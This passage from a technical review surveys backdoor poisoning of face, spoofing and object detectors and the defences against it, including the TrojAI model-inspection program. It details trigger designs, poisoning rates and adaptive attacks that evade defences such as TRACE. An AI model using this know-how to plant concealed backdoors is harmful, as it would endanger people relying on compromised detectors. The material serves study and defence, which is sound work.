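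With stronger edits and a poisoning rate of 2.78%, the attack succeeded 97.7% of the time with the smile alone and 99.3% with both attributes. Clean accuracy fell by less than 0.2 percentage points. A third version of the attack used an optimised direction that gave the faces rough skin, and it succeeded 97.1% of the time.

Han, Yang and colleagues tested several defences:

- **STRIP.** Mixing a face with other images damages the smile but often leaves a pixel pattern intact. The predictions for faces with natural triggers therefore varied about as much as those for ordinary faces, and STRIP could not reliably distinguish them.
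- **Neural Cleanse.** This model inspection method searches for the smallest pattern that sends images to each class, then looks for a class whose pattern is unusually small. Like Iwahana and colleagues' outlier test, it can't work with only two classes. Han, Yang and colleagues compared the two sizes directly instead, and most pixel triggers stood out more than the natural ones.
- **Changes to the image.** Rotating images by 10 degrees reduced the success rate of a BadNets patch in the corner from 99.8% to 11.0%, while the natural triggers still succeeded more than 98% of the time.
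- **Fine-pruning.** The success rate remained high after pruning.

In a test, 22 people considered 14% of the faces with the smile trigger suspicious, compared with 9% of those with both attributes and 2% of clean images. Natural-looking triggers are also a problem in face recognition. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes a backdoor activated by make-up.

The poisoned images contain no artificial pattern to find, but they are still generated faces with false labels. A detector trained on trusted data might classify them as fake, and a poison filter might separate them from real smiling faces. Han, Yang and colleagues tested neither. A defender could also sort known fakes by smile and age and measure the suspect detector's accuracy on each group. A sharp drop for broad smiles would be suspicious, although an unpoisoned detector can also have such weaknesses.

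### Photographs and screens in front of the camera

A face-spoofing detector protects a face recognition system from someone who holds up a printed photograph or a screen showing another person's face. The picture may show a real, unaltered face, so the detector looks for signs of paper or a screen, such as unusual reflections or a lack of depth.

Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, plant a backdoor that makes the detector accept one particular spoof image as live. They embed facial features from that image in live training faces, which look almost unchanged and keep their correct label. The attacker then shows the spoof image to the camera with no added pattern. This resembles the feature-collision attack, in which training images of one class are given features similar to those of a chosen input from another.

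The attack needs a great deal of poison. The injection rate appears to be the share of live images that the attacker replaces:

| Detector | Dataset and test | Injection rate | Average error before | Average error after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STDN | SiW, trained on prints and tested on screens | 50% | 12.7% | 19.1% | 100% |
| PatchNet | SiW, new expressions and poses | 60% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 100% |
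| PatchNet | OULU-NPU, new cameras | 80% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 43.3% |

Iwamatsu and colleagues describe STDN's error as almost unchanged, but it rose by more than six percentage points, which could alert an operator who knows the normal error rate. They used only one trigger image per dataset, so the results don't show how much the attack's success depends on the choice of image.

One possible reason for the high injection rates is that the embedding method uses a face recognition model, which learns to identify people and ignore differences in lighting and image quality. The embedded features may therefore describe the person in the spoof image better than they describe the screen.

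They tested no defences. Many poison filters would be a poor choice at these rates because they assume that most of the data is clean. The attack moves every poisoned face towards one person's features in a face recognition model, so it could be simpler to run such a model on the live training images and look for different people who appear to have the same identity.

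## Object detectors that miss or invent objects

A face-spoofing detector gives one result per picture, while an object detector lists every object it finds, with a box, a class and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each. Gu and colleagues attacked a traffic-sign detector of this kind in *BadNets*, but they only changed how it classified signs. A backdoor can also make an object detector miss an object or report one that doesn't exist.

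### From thousands of candidate boxes to a few

An object detector generates far more candidate boxes than it reports. According to *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the first stage of Faster R-CNN proposes about 17,100 boxes. The second stage scores the most promising ones for each class and for "background". YOLO, a one-stage detector, predicts boxes and class scores directly from a grid laid over the image.

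Many candidates cover the same object, so the detector has to remove duplicates. It measures the overlap of two boxes $A$ and $B$ by their intersection over union,

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Two 10-by-10 boxes, one shifted sideways by 2, share 80 of the 120 units of area they cover, so their IoU is 0.67. Non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set threshold, and repeats with the boxes that remain. It usually compares only boxes of the same class, so a "stop sign" box and a "speed limit" box can both be kept in the same place.

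DETR, a newer detector built on a transformer, doesn't need this step because its training matches each real object with exactly one prediction, which discourages duplicates.

### Why ordinary poison filters don't fit

Most of the poison filters described so far are designed for training samples that each have one label and one latent vector. But a street scene with three cars, a cyclist and a stop sign doesn't belong to a single class, and an object detector computes separate features for every candidate box.

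A defender could treat each labelled box as a sample and compare it with other boxes of the same class. This might reveal a mislabelled object, or an invented object whose box contains little except the trigger. But to teach a detector to overlook an object, an attacker deletes the object's box from the labels, so this comparison would never include it.

The detector learns to treat the candidates around that object as background. Ten such candidates would be about 0.06% of the 17,100 in the image. Even if every training image hid one object in this way, Tran and colleagues' guarantee for spectral signatures would apply only if the squared distance between the poisoned and clean means were about 10,000 times the largest ordinary variance, and background is an extremely varied class.

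### Four kinds of attack

*BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) defined four goals for an attacker who can change some training images and their labels but doesn't control training. Its main experiments used a small chessboard pattern as the trigger, "person" as the target class, and two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC with 20 classes and COCO with 80. The last four columns give attack success rates in per cent.

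| Goal | Change to the training data | Poisoning rate | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent an object | Add a trigger and a "person" box around it | 10% | 98.1 | 95.4 | 98.3 | 95.8 |
| Misclassify nearby objects | Put a trigger on each object and label it "person" | 30% | 88.2 | 62.8 | 75.7 | 59.4 |
| Misclassify the whole scene | Put one trigger in the corner and label every object "person" | 30% | 61.5 | 47.4 | 75.7 | 48.5 |
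| Hide an object | Put a trigger on each person and delete the person's box | 20% | 67.3 | 80.0 | 55.3 | 57.4 |

Inventing an object is easiest because the detector only has to learn what the trigger looks like. To hide a person, the trigger has to cancel the evidence from the rest of the body. Chan and colleagues counted a person as hidden when the detector's confidence fell below 0.5. By that measure, the same triggers hid fewer than 5% of people from unpoisoned detectors, so they don't work simply by covering part of the person.

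When the target class was "sheep", the success rate for hiding objects fell to 37.2%. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of sheep in the data, which limits how many boxes an attacker can delete. The poisoning rate in this test was 1% instead of 20%.

They also fine-tuned detectors on clean VOC images after poisoning them on COCO. The triggers still made the detectors report nonexistent objects more than 92% of the time and miss people 51% to 63% of the time, but misclassification fell below 19%. The two datasets define some classes differently, which may be why the trigger made detectors label 38% of cars as people but only 5% of televisions.

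### A false label beside the real one

A misclassification attack looks less successful if the detector also reports the object's real class. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the true detection rate, which is how often the detector still reports the real class. With the BadDet attack on COCO, detectors reported the target class for more than 99% of triggered objects, but they also reported the real class for 45% to 76% of them, depending on the detector.

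They then tested traffic-sign detectors on photographs of signs with a real blue square attached. The table gives results in per cent for detectors trained with the trigger at random positions on the signs. "Poison only" means BadDet for misclassification attacks and simply deleting the bounding box for hiding attacks. "With penalty" means BadDet+, in which the attacker also controls the training objective. FCOS is a one-stage detector, and DINO is a successor to DETR.

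| Detector | Misclassified, poison only | Real class still found | Misclassified, with penalty | Real class still found | Hidden, poison only | Hidden, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 73.5 | 84.3 | 80.6 | 39.7 | 14.7 | 62.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 97.8 | 99.5 | 85.8 | 28.8 | 0.6 | 63.2 |
| DINO | 75.2 | 28.7 | 80.8 | 19.0 | 71.7 | 76.8 |
| YOLOv5 | 81.2 | 17.9 | 67.4 | 34.6 | 20.1 | 68.8 |

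Faster R-CNN gave nearly every sign both the attacker's label and the correct one, so the effect on a car would depend on how its software handles contradictory labels.

Dunnett and colleagues attribute the differences to how each detector matches boxes to objects during training. Faster R-CNN and FCOS match several candidates to one object, so a few can keep the original class. They say DINO and YOLOv5 match only one, which concentrates the effect of the false label. Hiding an object is harder because its candidates are a tiny part of the background.

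BadDet+ adds a penalty for every candidate that overlaps a triggered object and still scores highly for the real class. For detectors that score each class independently, the penalty is

$$-\log\big[1-\sigma(z-\tau)\big],\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $z$ is the raw score for the real class and $\tau$ is a threshold. If $z$ is 4 above the threshold, the penalty is about 4.02. If it is 4 below, the penalty is only 0.02. Training therefore pushes the real class down on every overlapping candidate, and the ordinary training objective then favours either the target class or background.

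Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone can't reliably hide objects. This is true of most of the detectors they tested, but deleting boxes worked well on DINO, with a success rate of 94.4% when they added the trigger digitally at fixed positions. Raising the poisoning rate didn't make the attack reliable on the other detectors and often reduced their accuracy on clean images.

Chan and colleagues tested triggers at random positions within objects as well as at fixed ones, although Dunnett and colleagues say that earlier work had tested only fixed positions. With random positions, the success rates were 88.3% for nearby misclassification and 67.8% for hiding, almost the same as with fixed positions. But Chan and colleagues did not measure how often the real class remained. In Dunnett and colleagues' digital tests of BadDet on FCOS, it remained 34% of the time with fixed positions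 and 67% with random ones.

An attacker can hide objects without changing any labels. An earlier attack, Align, puts triggers in the background of training images, so the detector learns to associate the trigger with the absence of an object. Its success depends on the trigger's size. On Faster R-CNN, the success rate fell from 62% with a fixed-size trigger to 38% when Dunnett and colleagues scaled the trigger to each object. Training with triggers of random sizes restored the rate to 62%.

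Simple defenses gave limited protection against BadDet+. Fine-tuning on 50 or 100 clean images left the attack's success rate at hiding signs above 40% in most cases. No level of JPEG compression greatly weakened the attack without also seriously damaging ordinary detection.

### A mug that works almost anywhere

A trigger that always appears in one corner of the training images may not work elsewhere in an image. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained DETR with a BadNets patch in the top-left corner. Averaged over six attack goals, the success rate was 94.4% with the patch in that corner but only 20.5% over a grid of positions across the image. Training with the trigger at two positions raised the success rate, but mainly near those positions.

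Their own trigger is a mug, photographed from several angles. They inserted it into training images at many positions and sizes, which raised the average success rate across the grid to 91.4%. This shows that a detector can learn to respond to an ordinary object almost anywhere in the picture.

It is weaker evidence for an attack in the physical world because, in the main experiments, Liu and colleagues pasted the mug into the test images digitally. The attacker also controlled all of training and poisoned 30% of the data to cause misclassification or 70% to hide objects. Performance on clean images usually changed little. But when the goal was to invent objects of arbitrary classes, mean average precision, a standard measure of how accurately a detector classifies and locates objects, fell from 72.2% to 64.4%.

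### A person under an umbrella

Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, use a relation between two ordinary objects as the trigger. The attacker needs to change only labels, as a dishonest annotator could. In their main example, the backdoor activates when a person holds an umbrella overhead. The boxes must meet two conditions:

- The left and right edges of the person's box lie between those of the umbrella's box.
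- The top of the person's box lies between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box.

A program can find all the matching pairs from the existing labels. Zhao and colleagues found 1,779 suitable images among the 118,287 in COCO's training set, a poisoning rate of 1.5%. They either changed the person's label to "stop sign" or deleted it. The attack needed a poisoning rate of about 0.9% to work reliably, so an attacker has to choose a relation common enough in the data.

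They tested two versions of YOLO on nine videos filmed with a phone. In six videos with different lighting, distances and angles, average success rates were between 98.8% and 99.7%. In the other three, where the umbrella moved relative to the person, the averages were between 95.4% and 98.0%.

The backdoor sometimes activated when the umbrella was in the wrong place. False-trigger rates averaged between 0.5% and 3.9% but reached 11% in one video, mainly when the boxes almost met the conditions. These rates come from thousands of frames, but neighbouring frames are very similar, and the three videos with a moving umbrella included only two people and two umbrellas. The rates are therefore good evidence that the attack can work under real conditions, but weaker evidence of how reliable it would be with other people and umbrellas.

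Because the images are unaltered, searching them for strange patches would find nothing. A defender could instead run a separately trained detector over the dataset and compare its boxes with the labels. Labels would often be missing for people under umbrellas, but not for people elsewhere. Ordinary annotation errors might hide a small difference, but a systematic one should stand out.

### What is known about latent space

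The evidence on how these backdoors change a detector's internal representations is mostly indirect. Besides the trigger neurons in *BadNets*, it includes work by Zhang and colleagues, who compared a YOLO detector's activation maps with and without a trigger that hides objects. When the trigger was present, activation faded around it and shifted to distant parts of the image.

Zhao and colleagues examined one of YOLOv3's output grids, in which each cell predicts class probabilities for part of the image. In a picture of three people, the probability of "stop sign" was high only for the person who met the umbrella condition. A finer grid showed no such response, probably because each of its cells draws on too little of the image to include both the person and the umbrella. Both grids contain the model's outputs rather than its latent vectors.

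Dunnett and colleagues' theory assumes that a triggered object's latent vector is the sum of its ordinary features and a separate trigger feature uncorrelated with them. This is close to assuming latent separability, and they don't measure whether it holds. The umbrella attack is a reason to doubt that it does, because people who stand near an umbrella without meeting the condition keep their correct labels. They probably act like TaCT's cover images, forcing the detector to combine several features.

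The defences in these papers work on the trained detector. The papers do not report whether the latent vectors of individual poisoned objects form a separate cluster, or how well a poison filter finds the poisoned training images.

### Screening a scene by changing it

Chan and colleagues proposed Detector Cleanse, an input-screening method that applies STRIP's mixing test to each box the detector reports. A trigger that creates or changes an object should keep the prediction unusually stable, while one that hides an object should make it unusually uncertain. The method flags an image if any box's average entropy is outside the normal range.

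They report about 87% to 91% accuracy for three of the four attacks at a middle setting. The accuracy and two error rates add up to 100%, so the error rates seem to be shares of all the images, half of which were clean and half triggered. If so, the method flagged about 10% of clean images and missed 8% of the images with invented objects and 15% of those with hidden ones. It did much worse against the umbrella attack, catching 5 of 30 images that caused misclassification and 1 of 30 that hid the person.

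Zhang and colleagues' method, TRACE, needs neither the detector's weights nor its training data. It relies on two differences between triggers and ordinary objects. A detector is often less confident about an object in an unfamiliar setting, but its confidence in an invented object hardly changes with the background. A trigger that hides objects also tends to hide anything placed near it. TRACE uses both effects:

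1. Blend 30 unrelated backgrounds faintly into copies of the image and record how much the confidence in each detected object varies.
2. Ignore objects that closely resemble a reference picture of their class, since a detector may recognise something as uniform as a stop sign against any background. Keep the lowest variance among the other objects.
3. Paste small stop signs at random points in the image, in 50 rounds. Record where the detector's confidence in them drops and whether other objects appear when a stop sign covers a trigger.
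4. Flag the image if the results vary unusually little between backgrounds, or unusually much between stop-sign positions.

The final score is $\sigma(V_s)-\sigma(V_b)$, where $V_s$ is the variance from the stop-sign test and $V_b$ is the lowest variance from the background test. An image is suspicious when the score exceeds a threshold.

Zhang and colleagues scored each method by how well it ranks triggered images above clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Across six combinations of detector and dataset, TRACE averaged between 0.82 and 0.91, and Detector Cleanse between 0.63 and 0.66. Four methods designed for image classifiers, including STRIP and SCALE-UP, averaged between 0.46 and 0.60. TRACE was often weakest against a backdoor activated by two natural objects appearing together, scoring between 0.75 and 0.85. Zhao and colleagues didn't test TRACE on their umbrella trigger, which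 is similar but also depends on where the objects are.

These scores don't give the false positive rate at a practical threshold, which matters for a camera that takes many pictures every second. TRACE also runs the detector about 80 times per image at the recommended settings, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the extra time as a limitation.

They also tested an attacker who knows TRACE, controls training, and adds a penalty that makes clean and triggered images respond alike to TRACE's changes. Each cell below gives TRACE's score, followed by the attack success rate in per cent.

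| Goal | Penalty weight 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent an object | 0.942 / 97.5 | 0.879 / 94.4 | 0.747 / 84.3 | 0.620 / 73.3 |
| Hide an object | 0.851 / 89.3 | 0.794 / 84.1 | 0.576 / 75.2 | 0.594 / 58.3 |
| Misclassify an object | 0.929 / 94.7 | 0.886 / 93.3 | 0.702 / 81.0 | 0.614 / 68.1 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that TRACE resists adaptive attacks because evading it makes the backdoor less effective. But an attacker might well accept that loss. At a weight of 0.0001, TRACE is only slightly better than chance at finding triggers that hide objects, and those triggers still work three times out of four.

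### Counting predictions before suppression

Non-maximum suppression discards most of a detector's predictions, but some of those it discards may reveal a backdoor. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a model-inspection method called DistScan. The idea is that a clean detector's predictions before suppression reflect how common each class was in its training data, while a backdoor distorts these proportions even when no trigger is present.

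The defender runs the detector on a small set of clean images, keeps every prediction with a confidence of at least 0.0005, and counts the predictions in each class. Let $P$ be the resulting class proportions, $Q$ the proportions in the training data, and $M=(P+Q)/2$. DistScan measures the difference between $P$ and $Q$ by their Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_c P_c\log\frac{P_c}{M_c}+\tfrac12\sum_c Q_c\log\frac{Q_c}{M_c}.$$

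The divergence is zero when the proportions are identical. If two classes were equally common in training but make up 80% and 20% of the predictions, the divergence is about 0.05, using natural logarithms. DistScan flags the detector when the divergence exceeds a threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested it on three attacks that affect a whole scene. One misclassifies every object, another hides every object, and the third fills the image with invented objects. For each combination of dataset (VOC or COCO) and architecture (YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN), they trained 18 clean detectors and 18 for each attack, a total of $4\times18\times2\times2=288$. They kept only backdoored detectors that worked well on clean images and failed almost completely on triggered ones.

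The table shows the percentage of detectors that DistScan classified correctly.

| Attack | YOLOv5, VOC | YOLOv5, COCO | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassify every object | 100 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 100 |
| Hide every object | 100 | 97.2 | 100 | 94.4 |
| Flood the scene with objects | 100 | 100 | 97.2 | 91.7 |

The average is 97.0%. An existing method that searches for the trigger classified every detector as clean. Another, which looks for disagreement between Faster R-CNN's two stages, averaged 68.5%. It doesn't work on YOLOv5, so the 27-point improvement that Wang and colleagues report applies only to Faster R-CNN.

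Most of DistScan's errors were missed backdoors. In each of the three settings with 91.7% accuracy, it missed 3 of 18 backdoored detectors. It flagged a clean detector in only one setting. But Wang and colleagues chose each threshold to maximize accuracy on the same detectors they tested, which makes these results optimistic. They also describe a way to set the threshold from clean detectors alone.

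The method is sensitive to its settings on Faster R-CNN. Wang and colleagues use cropped pictures of single objects there, because the detector's second stage learns from individual regions instead of whole scenes. Using full images instead lowered accuracy on VOC from 96.3% to 67.6%. On COCO, raising the minimum confidence from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 67.6%.

DistScan was also less reliable against the more local attacks from *BadDet*. In a further test on 360 detectors, which included these attacks and two more architectures, it ranked a backdoored detector above a clean one with an average probability of 0.87. The counts can still indicate the attacker's goal, because attacks that misclassify or invent objects raise the frequency of the target class, while attacks that hide objects lower it.

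The defender needs to know how many objects of each class the training images contained, but doesn't need the images themselves. The TrojAI program supplies these counts with its test models. Elsewhere, they may come from the provider who trained the detector, who could dishonestly publish false counts that match the backdoored detector's predictions. An attacker who controls training could also add a penalty that keeps the predictions close to the true class proportions. Wang and colleagues' main experiments don't cover this possibility.

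## Inspecting a finished model without its training data: the TrojAI program

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, created the TrojAI program for organisations that get a finished model without its training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes what the program's teams learned after work began in 2020. Their main task was to inspect models. Finding poisoned training data was outside the program's scope, apart from some limited exploration.

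### Hidden models and changing rounds

The program's testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and divided them into rounds. In a typical round, each team received a set of labelled models for developing its inspection method. It then submitted the method as a program, which NIST ran without internet access on a hidden set of models. A team could still adapt to the hidden set by submitting many versions, so the testers held back another set to check for this.

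Several rounds used detectors of the kinds attacked in earlier sections:

- **Images.** The early models classified traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. The triggers were coloured polygons or photo filters, and some worked only on one class or in one position. A model could have up to four.
- **Object detection.** The trigger made the model delete, invent, move or misclassify a box.
- **PDF and Android malware.** The testers used a clean-label attack much like Severi and colleagues'. The Android triggers changed only the permissions and hardware listed in an app's manifest.
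- **Windows malware.** MalConv networks identified the packer, a tool that compresses or disguises a program, rather than deciding whether the program was malicious. The trigger was an extra section of bytes.
- **Network traffic.** The models read the first 784 bytes of a connection as a 28-by-28 picture. Triggers changed only the packets' contents, so their headers remained valid.

Other rounds covered language models and agents trained by reinforcement learning.

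The program first scored methods by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Assigning a clean model a 99% probability of being backdoored incurred a penalty of 4.6, compared with 0.69 for assigning 50%. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and the program later switched to AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold for calling a model backdoored, but a company inspecting a single detector still has to choose one.

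### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Weight analysis examines a model's parameters without running it on any inputs. One version, from the International Computer Science Institute, works as follows:

1. Collect clean and backdoored models trained for a similar task.
2. For each layer of each model, compute statistics such as the mean, the spread, the extremes and the largest singular values of the weights.
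3. Train a classifier to distinguish the two groups of models by these statistics.
4. Apply the classifier to the suspect model.

Another version uses individual weights. It subtracts the weights of a reference model, rescales each layer's weights, and keeps the 25 groups of weights that best separate clean from backdoored models. It then selects the 1,000 most useful weights from these groups and fits a logistic regression on them. With millions of weights and only a few hundred labelled models, some weights will separate the two groups by chance, so this approach can easily overfit.

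It also assumes that a given weight plays a similar role in every model, which is reasonable when all the models started from the same pretrained network. But two networks trained from different random weights can end up with the same features in a different order, because rearranging hidden neurons along with their connections doesn't change what a network computes. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them removes the effect of this order. On models trained from random starting points, sorting raised AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for German traffic signs. On TrojAI's ResNet image classifiers, it lowered AUC from 1.0 to 0.80, presumably because it discarded useful information about each weight's position.

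A simpler method from the University of California, San Diego examines only the decision layer. A backdoored model has to assign triggered inputs with features from many classes to the target class, so that class's weight vector tends to accumulate positive weights. The method adds up each class's weights and tests whether one total is unusually large. A larger total is compatible with the earlier finding by Gu, Javidi and colleagues that the target class had a shorter weight vector on CIFAR-10. For example, (1,1,1,1) has a larger sum than (3,−1,−1,0) but a smaller length. The test can't work for a detector with only two outputs, because it divides the gap between the largest and second-largest totals by the range of all the totals, and with two classes that ratio is always 1.

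Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis works best on small models. In a large network trained for a simple task, many weights are barely needed, and small changes spread across them can add up to a backdoor without standing out.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger by finding a change that makes the model choose a particular class. The approach goes back to Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that searches for changes to the image and looks for a class that is unusually easy to make the model choose. Iwahana and colleagues' later test also looks for such a class, but searches for shifts in latent space.

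For each class $t$, Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, whose values between 0 and 1 control how much of the pattern covers each pixel:

$$\min_{m,p}\;\sum_{x}\mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1.$$

Here $f$ is the suspect model, and $x$ runs over clean images from the other classes. The first term is small when $f$ labels the patched images $t$, and the second is small when the mask covers little of the image. The method repeats the search for every class and flags any class whose mask is much smaller than the others.

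Finding a trigger that affects only one class requires a separate search for each pair of source and target classes. With 43 kinds of traffic sign, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43. K-Arm, a method from a team led by Purdue University, runs each search a little at a time and concentrates on those where the trigger is small or shrinking quickly. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods.

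Neural Cleanse's mask also works better for patches than for photo filters, which change the whole image, so the Purdue team's UNICORN searches for a transformation of the image along with the mask and pattern. Other methods start from neurons that seem to control the backdoor or search for a change in latent space.

### Object detection and the limits of transfer

Trigger inversion is harder for an object detector, because the search must also consider which objects and candidate boxes the trigger affects. Existing methods took an average of 50 hours per model, but the first object-detection round allowed 10 minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN finishes in a few hundred seconds:

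1. Use a few clean images to choose the pairs of classes most likely to be involved in an attack.
2. Place a trial trigger near an object and adjust it so that the surrounding boxes change to the target class. The trigger must be a polygon, but its shape can vary.
3. Keep only the boxes whose confidence in the target class is rising, and continue adjusting the trigger.
4. Flag the model if the finished trigger changes enough images with enough confidence.

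The last step matters because optimised patches can change the output of an ordinary detector more than half the time. ODSCAN averaged 0.94 accuracy on 594 models from two rounds, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from image classification.

The table shows AUC for several rounds. The weight-statistics column uses the layer-by-layer method, and the linear column uses selected individual weights. The last column gives the best result that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion. Some of the figures may not come from the hidden test sets.

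| Round | Weight statistics | Linear weight classifier | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | – | 0.71 |

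The linear classifier fell from 0.96 in the first object-detection round to chance in the second. No other setting the team tried scored above 0.56 in the second round. The Purdue team says the first round was easier for classifiers of this kind because it used one dataset and two architectures, while the second used several datasets and more varied architectures. That explanation favours their own method, but one would expect such a fall if the classifier had learned what backdoored models looked like in one narrow collection.

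Detection methods seem to transfer to new triggers more easily when the task and architectures stay the same. On classifiers of clothing images, the linear method with sorted weights reached an AUC of up to 0.99 even when the training and test models had different triggers. But Reese and colleagues found that methods developed for one domain often fail in another, and that adapting them took considerable work.

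The malware results also depended heavily on how a team used the weights. On PDF detectors, a method based on histograms of weights scored 0.67, and one that learned from the raw weights scored 0.80. Analysing the gradients of the weights on inputs with candidate triggers raised the score to 0.91. The same approach scored 0.51 in the second object-detection round, perhaps because the candidate triggers there didn't activate the backdoors.

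Trigger inversion may score well and still fail against an attacker who knows about it. Teams in the program observed that a backdoored model's output usually changes slowly around a triggered input, which helps a gradient search find the trigger. They built an attack, GRASP, that alters this behaviour, and it evaded gradient-based inversion.

### Removing a class's ordinary features

Searches for a trigger can also fail because some classes are naturally easy to reach. A class with distinctive features may look as suspicious as the backdoor's target class, especially when the backdoor is weak. Yang, Miller and Kesidis address this in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) by suppressing each class's ordinary features during the search.

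Suppose an inspection method scores each class by the length of its weight vector, which is the highest output that an input of length 1 can produce for that class. A clean class has a vector of length 6, all from its ordinary features. The target class's vector has a component of 4 from its ordinary features and a perpendicular component of 3 from the trigger. Its length is $\sqrt{4^2+3^2}=5$, so the method rates the clean class as more suspicious. If the method may use only inputs perpendicular to each class's ordinary features, the clean class scores 0 and the target class scores 3.

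In a deep network, the ordinary features are harder to isolate. For each class $t$, the method uses ten clean images to learn a mask $v_t$ over the last convolutional layer. The features that the mask keeps should be enough to identify the class, and those it removes should not. If $\phi(z)$ is the feature vector of a trial input $z$, and $D_t$ is the set of clean images, the penalty is

$$C_t(z)=\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\max\Big\{0,\;\cos\big(\phi(z),\,v_t\odot\phi(x)\big)\Big\}.$$

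This penalty steers a search away from inputs that resemble the class's real members. Yang, Miller and Kesidis added it to two existing searches, Neural Cleanse and MMBD. MMBD looks for an input that makes the model score one class above all the others by the largest margin.

The table gives the percentage of correct results on CIFAR-10 for backdoors that affect a single source class. Each figure covers ten models with five runs on each, and a result on a backdoored model counts as correct only if the method also identifies the target class. The researchers present the mixed-label attack as new, but it closely resembles TaCT in using correctly labelled cover images from other classes.

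| Model | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse with penalty | MMBD | MMBD with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72 | 70 | 86 | 96 |
| BadNets | 94 | 90 | 66 | 96 |
| BadNets, mixed labels | 48 | 66 | 40 | 70 |
| One pixel | 78 | 96 | 68 | 100 |
| Blend | 60 | 76 | 52 | 84 |
| WaNet | 0 | 14 | 0 | 20 |
| BPP | 0 | 8 | 0 | 36 |

The penalty helped in most cases, but WaNet and BPP remained difficult to detect. Yang, Miller and Kesidis chose about the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked well. When they raised the rate to 10% for four attacks that affect every class, including WaNet and BPP, MMBD with the penalty was correct 88% to 100% of the time. This agrees with Lukas and Kerschbaum's finding that backdoors are harder to detect when less of the data is poisoned.

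The method works less well when the trigger uses the same features as the target class. BPP was the hardest of eight attacks to find when every class was a source, and its triggered images overlapped most with the target class's ordinary features in the layer used for the penalty.

MMBD's results varied widely across the latent-space attacks described earlier. It found no backdoors in ten models trained with Tan and Shokri's discriminator, and adding the penalty raised its detection rate to 40%. With Adaptive-Blend, where the attacker controls only the data, MMBD with the penalty was correct 98% of the time. Lukas and Kerschbaum's results on ImageNet had also shown that hiding the poisoned samples doesn't necessarily hide the backdoor in the model.

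Yang, Miller and Kesidis also designed a trigger to defeat their method. They blended pieces of a dog's face into images labelled "dog", so that the trigger contained the target class's own features. The method still found the backdoor in at least 90% of runs. They didn't test an attacker who trains the model against the penalty.

### A poisoned class without a trigger

Trigger inversion assumes that a small change can send many inputs to the target class. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026) study data poisoning that needs no such change in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. The attacker adds training examples from a category the model has no label for and labels them as a known class. For example, a malware detector might learn to treat a whole family of malicious programs as benign. The attacker can then submit new members of that family without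 altering them.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the researchers removed one of the ten classes from the list of labels and relabelled all its training images as another class, repeating this for all 90 ordered pairs of classes. On average, the models gave 93.4% of new images from the removed class the new label. Accuracy on the nine remaining classes was 93.0%, compared with 93.5% for clean models. On ten classes from Tiny ImageNet, the attack success rate was 77.2%.

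The paper doesn't give the baseline needed to interpret these rates. A clean model without a "cat" label still has to put cats in some class, and may classify many of them as dogs. The attack also poisoned half of the target class, by adding all 5,000 images of the hidden class to the 5,000 already there.

To inspect a model for this attack, the researchers search for an input that looks unlike every known class but still receives a confident label. They minimise

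$$C(z)+\beta H(z),$$

where $C(z)$ is the average similarity between the input and the ordinary features of all the known classes, and $H(z)$ is the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities. A low entropy means that the model is confident. The method repeats the search from 64 starting points and flags the model if a confident result has an unusually low similarity.

Its AUC was 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 0.60 and 0.36 for Neural Cleanse and 0.58 and 0.60 for MMBD. These figures are imprecise because there were only ten clean models for each dataset. The search can also produce a rough picture of the hidden category. When the category was "airplane", for instance, many of the pictures contained cross shapes resembling a body and wings. An inspector could use such a picture to judge whether the model had learned something it shouldn't have.

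### When nobody planted the trigger

An inspector may find an input that reliably changes a model's output even if no one attacked the model. If most training photographs of cows show grass, a model may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans, and an attacker can exploit them without poisoning anything.

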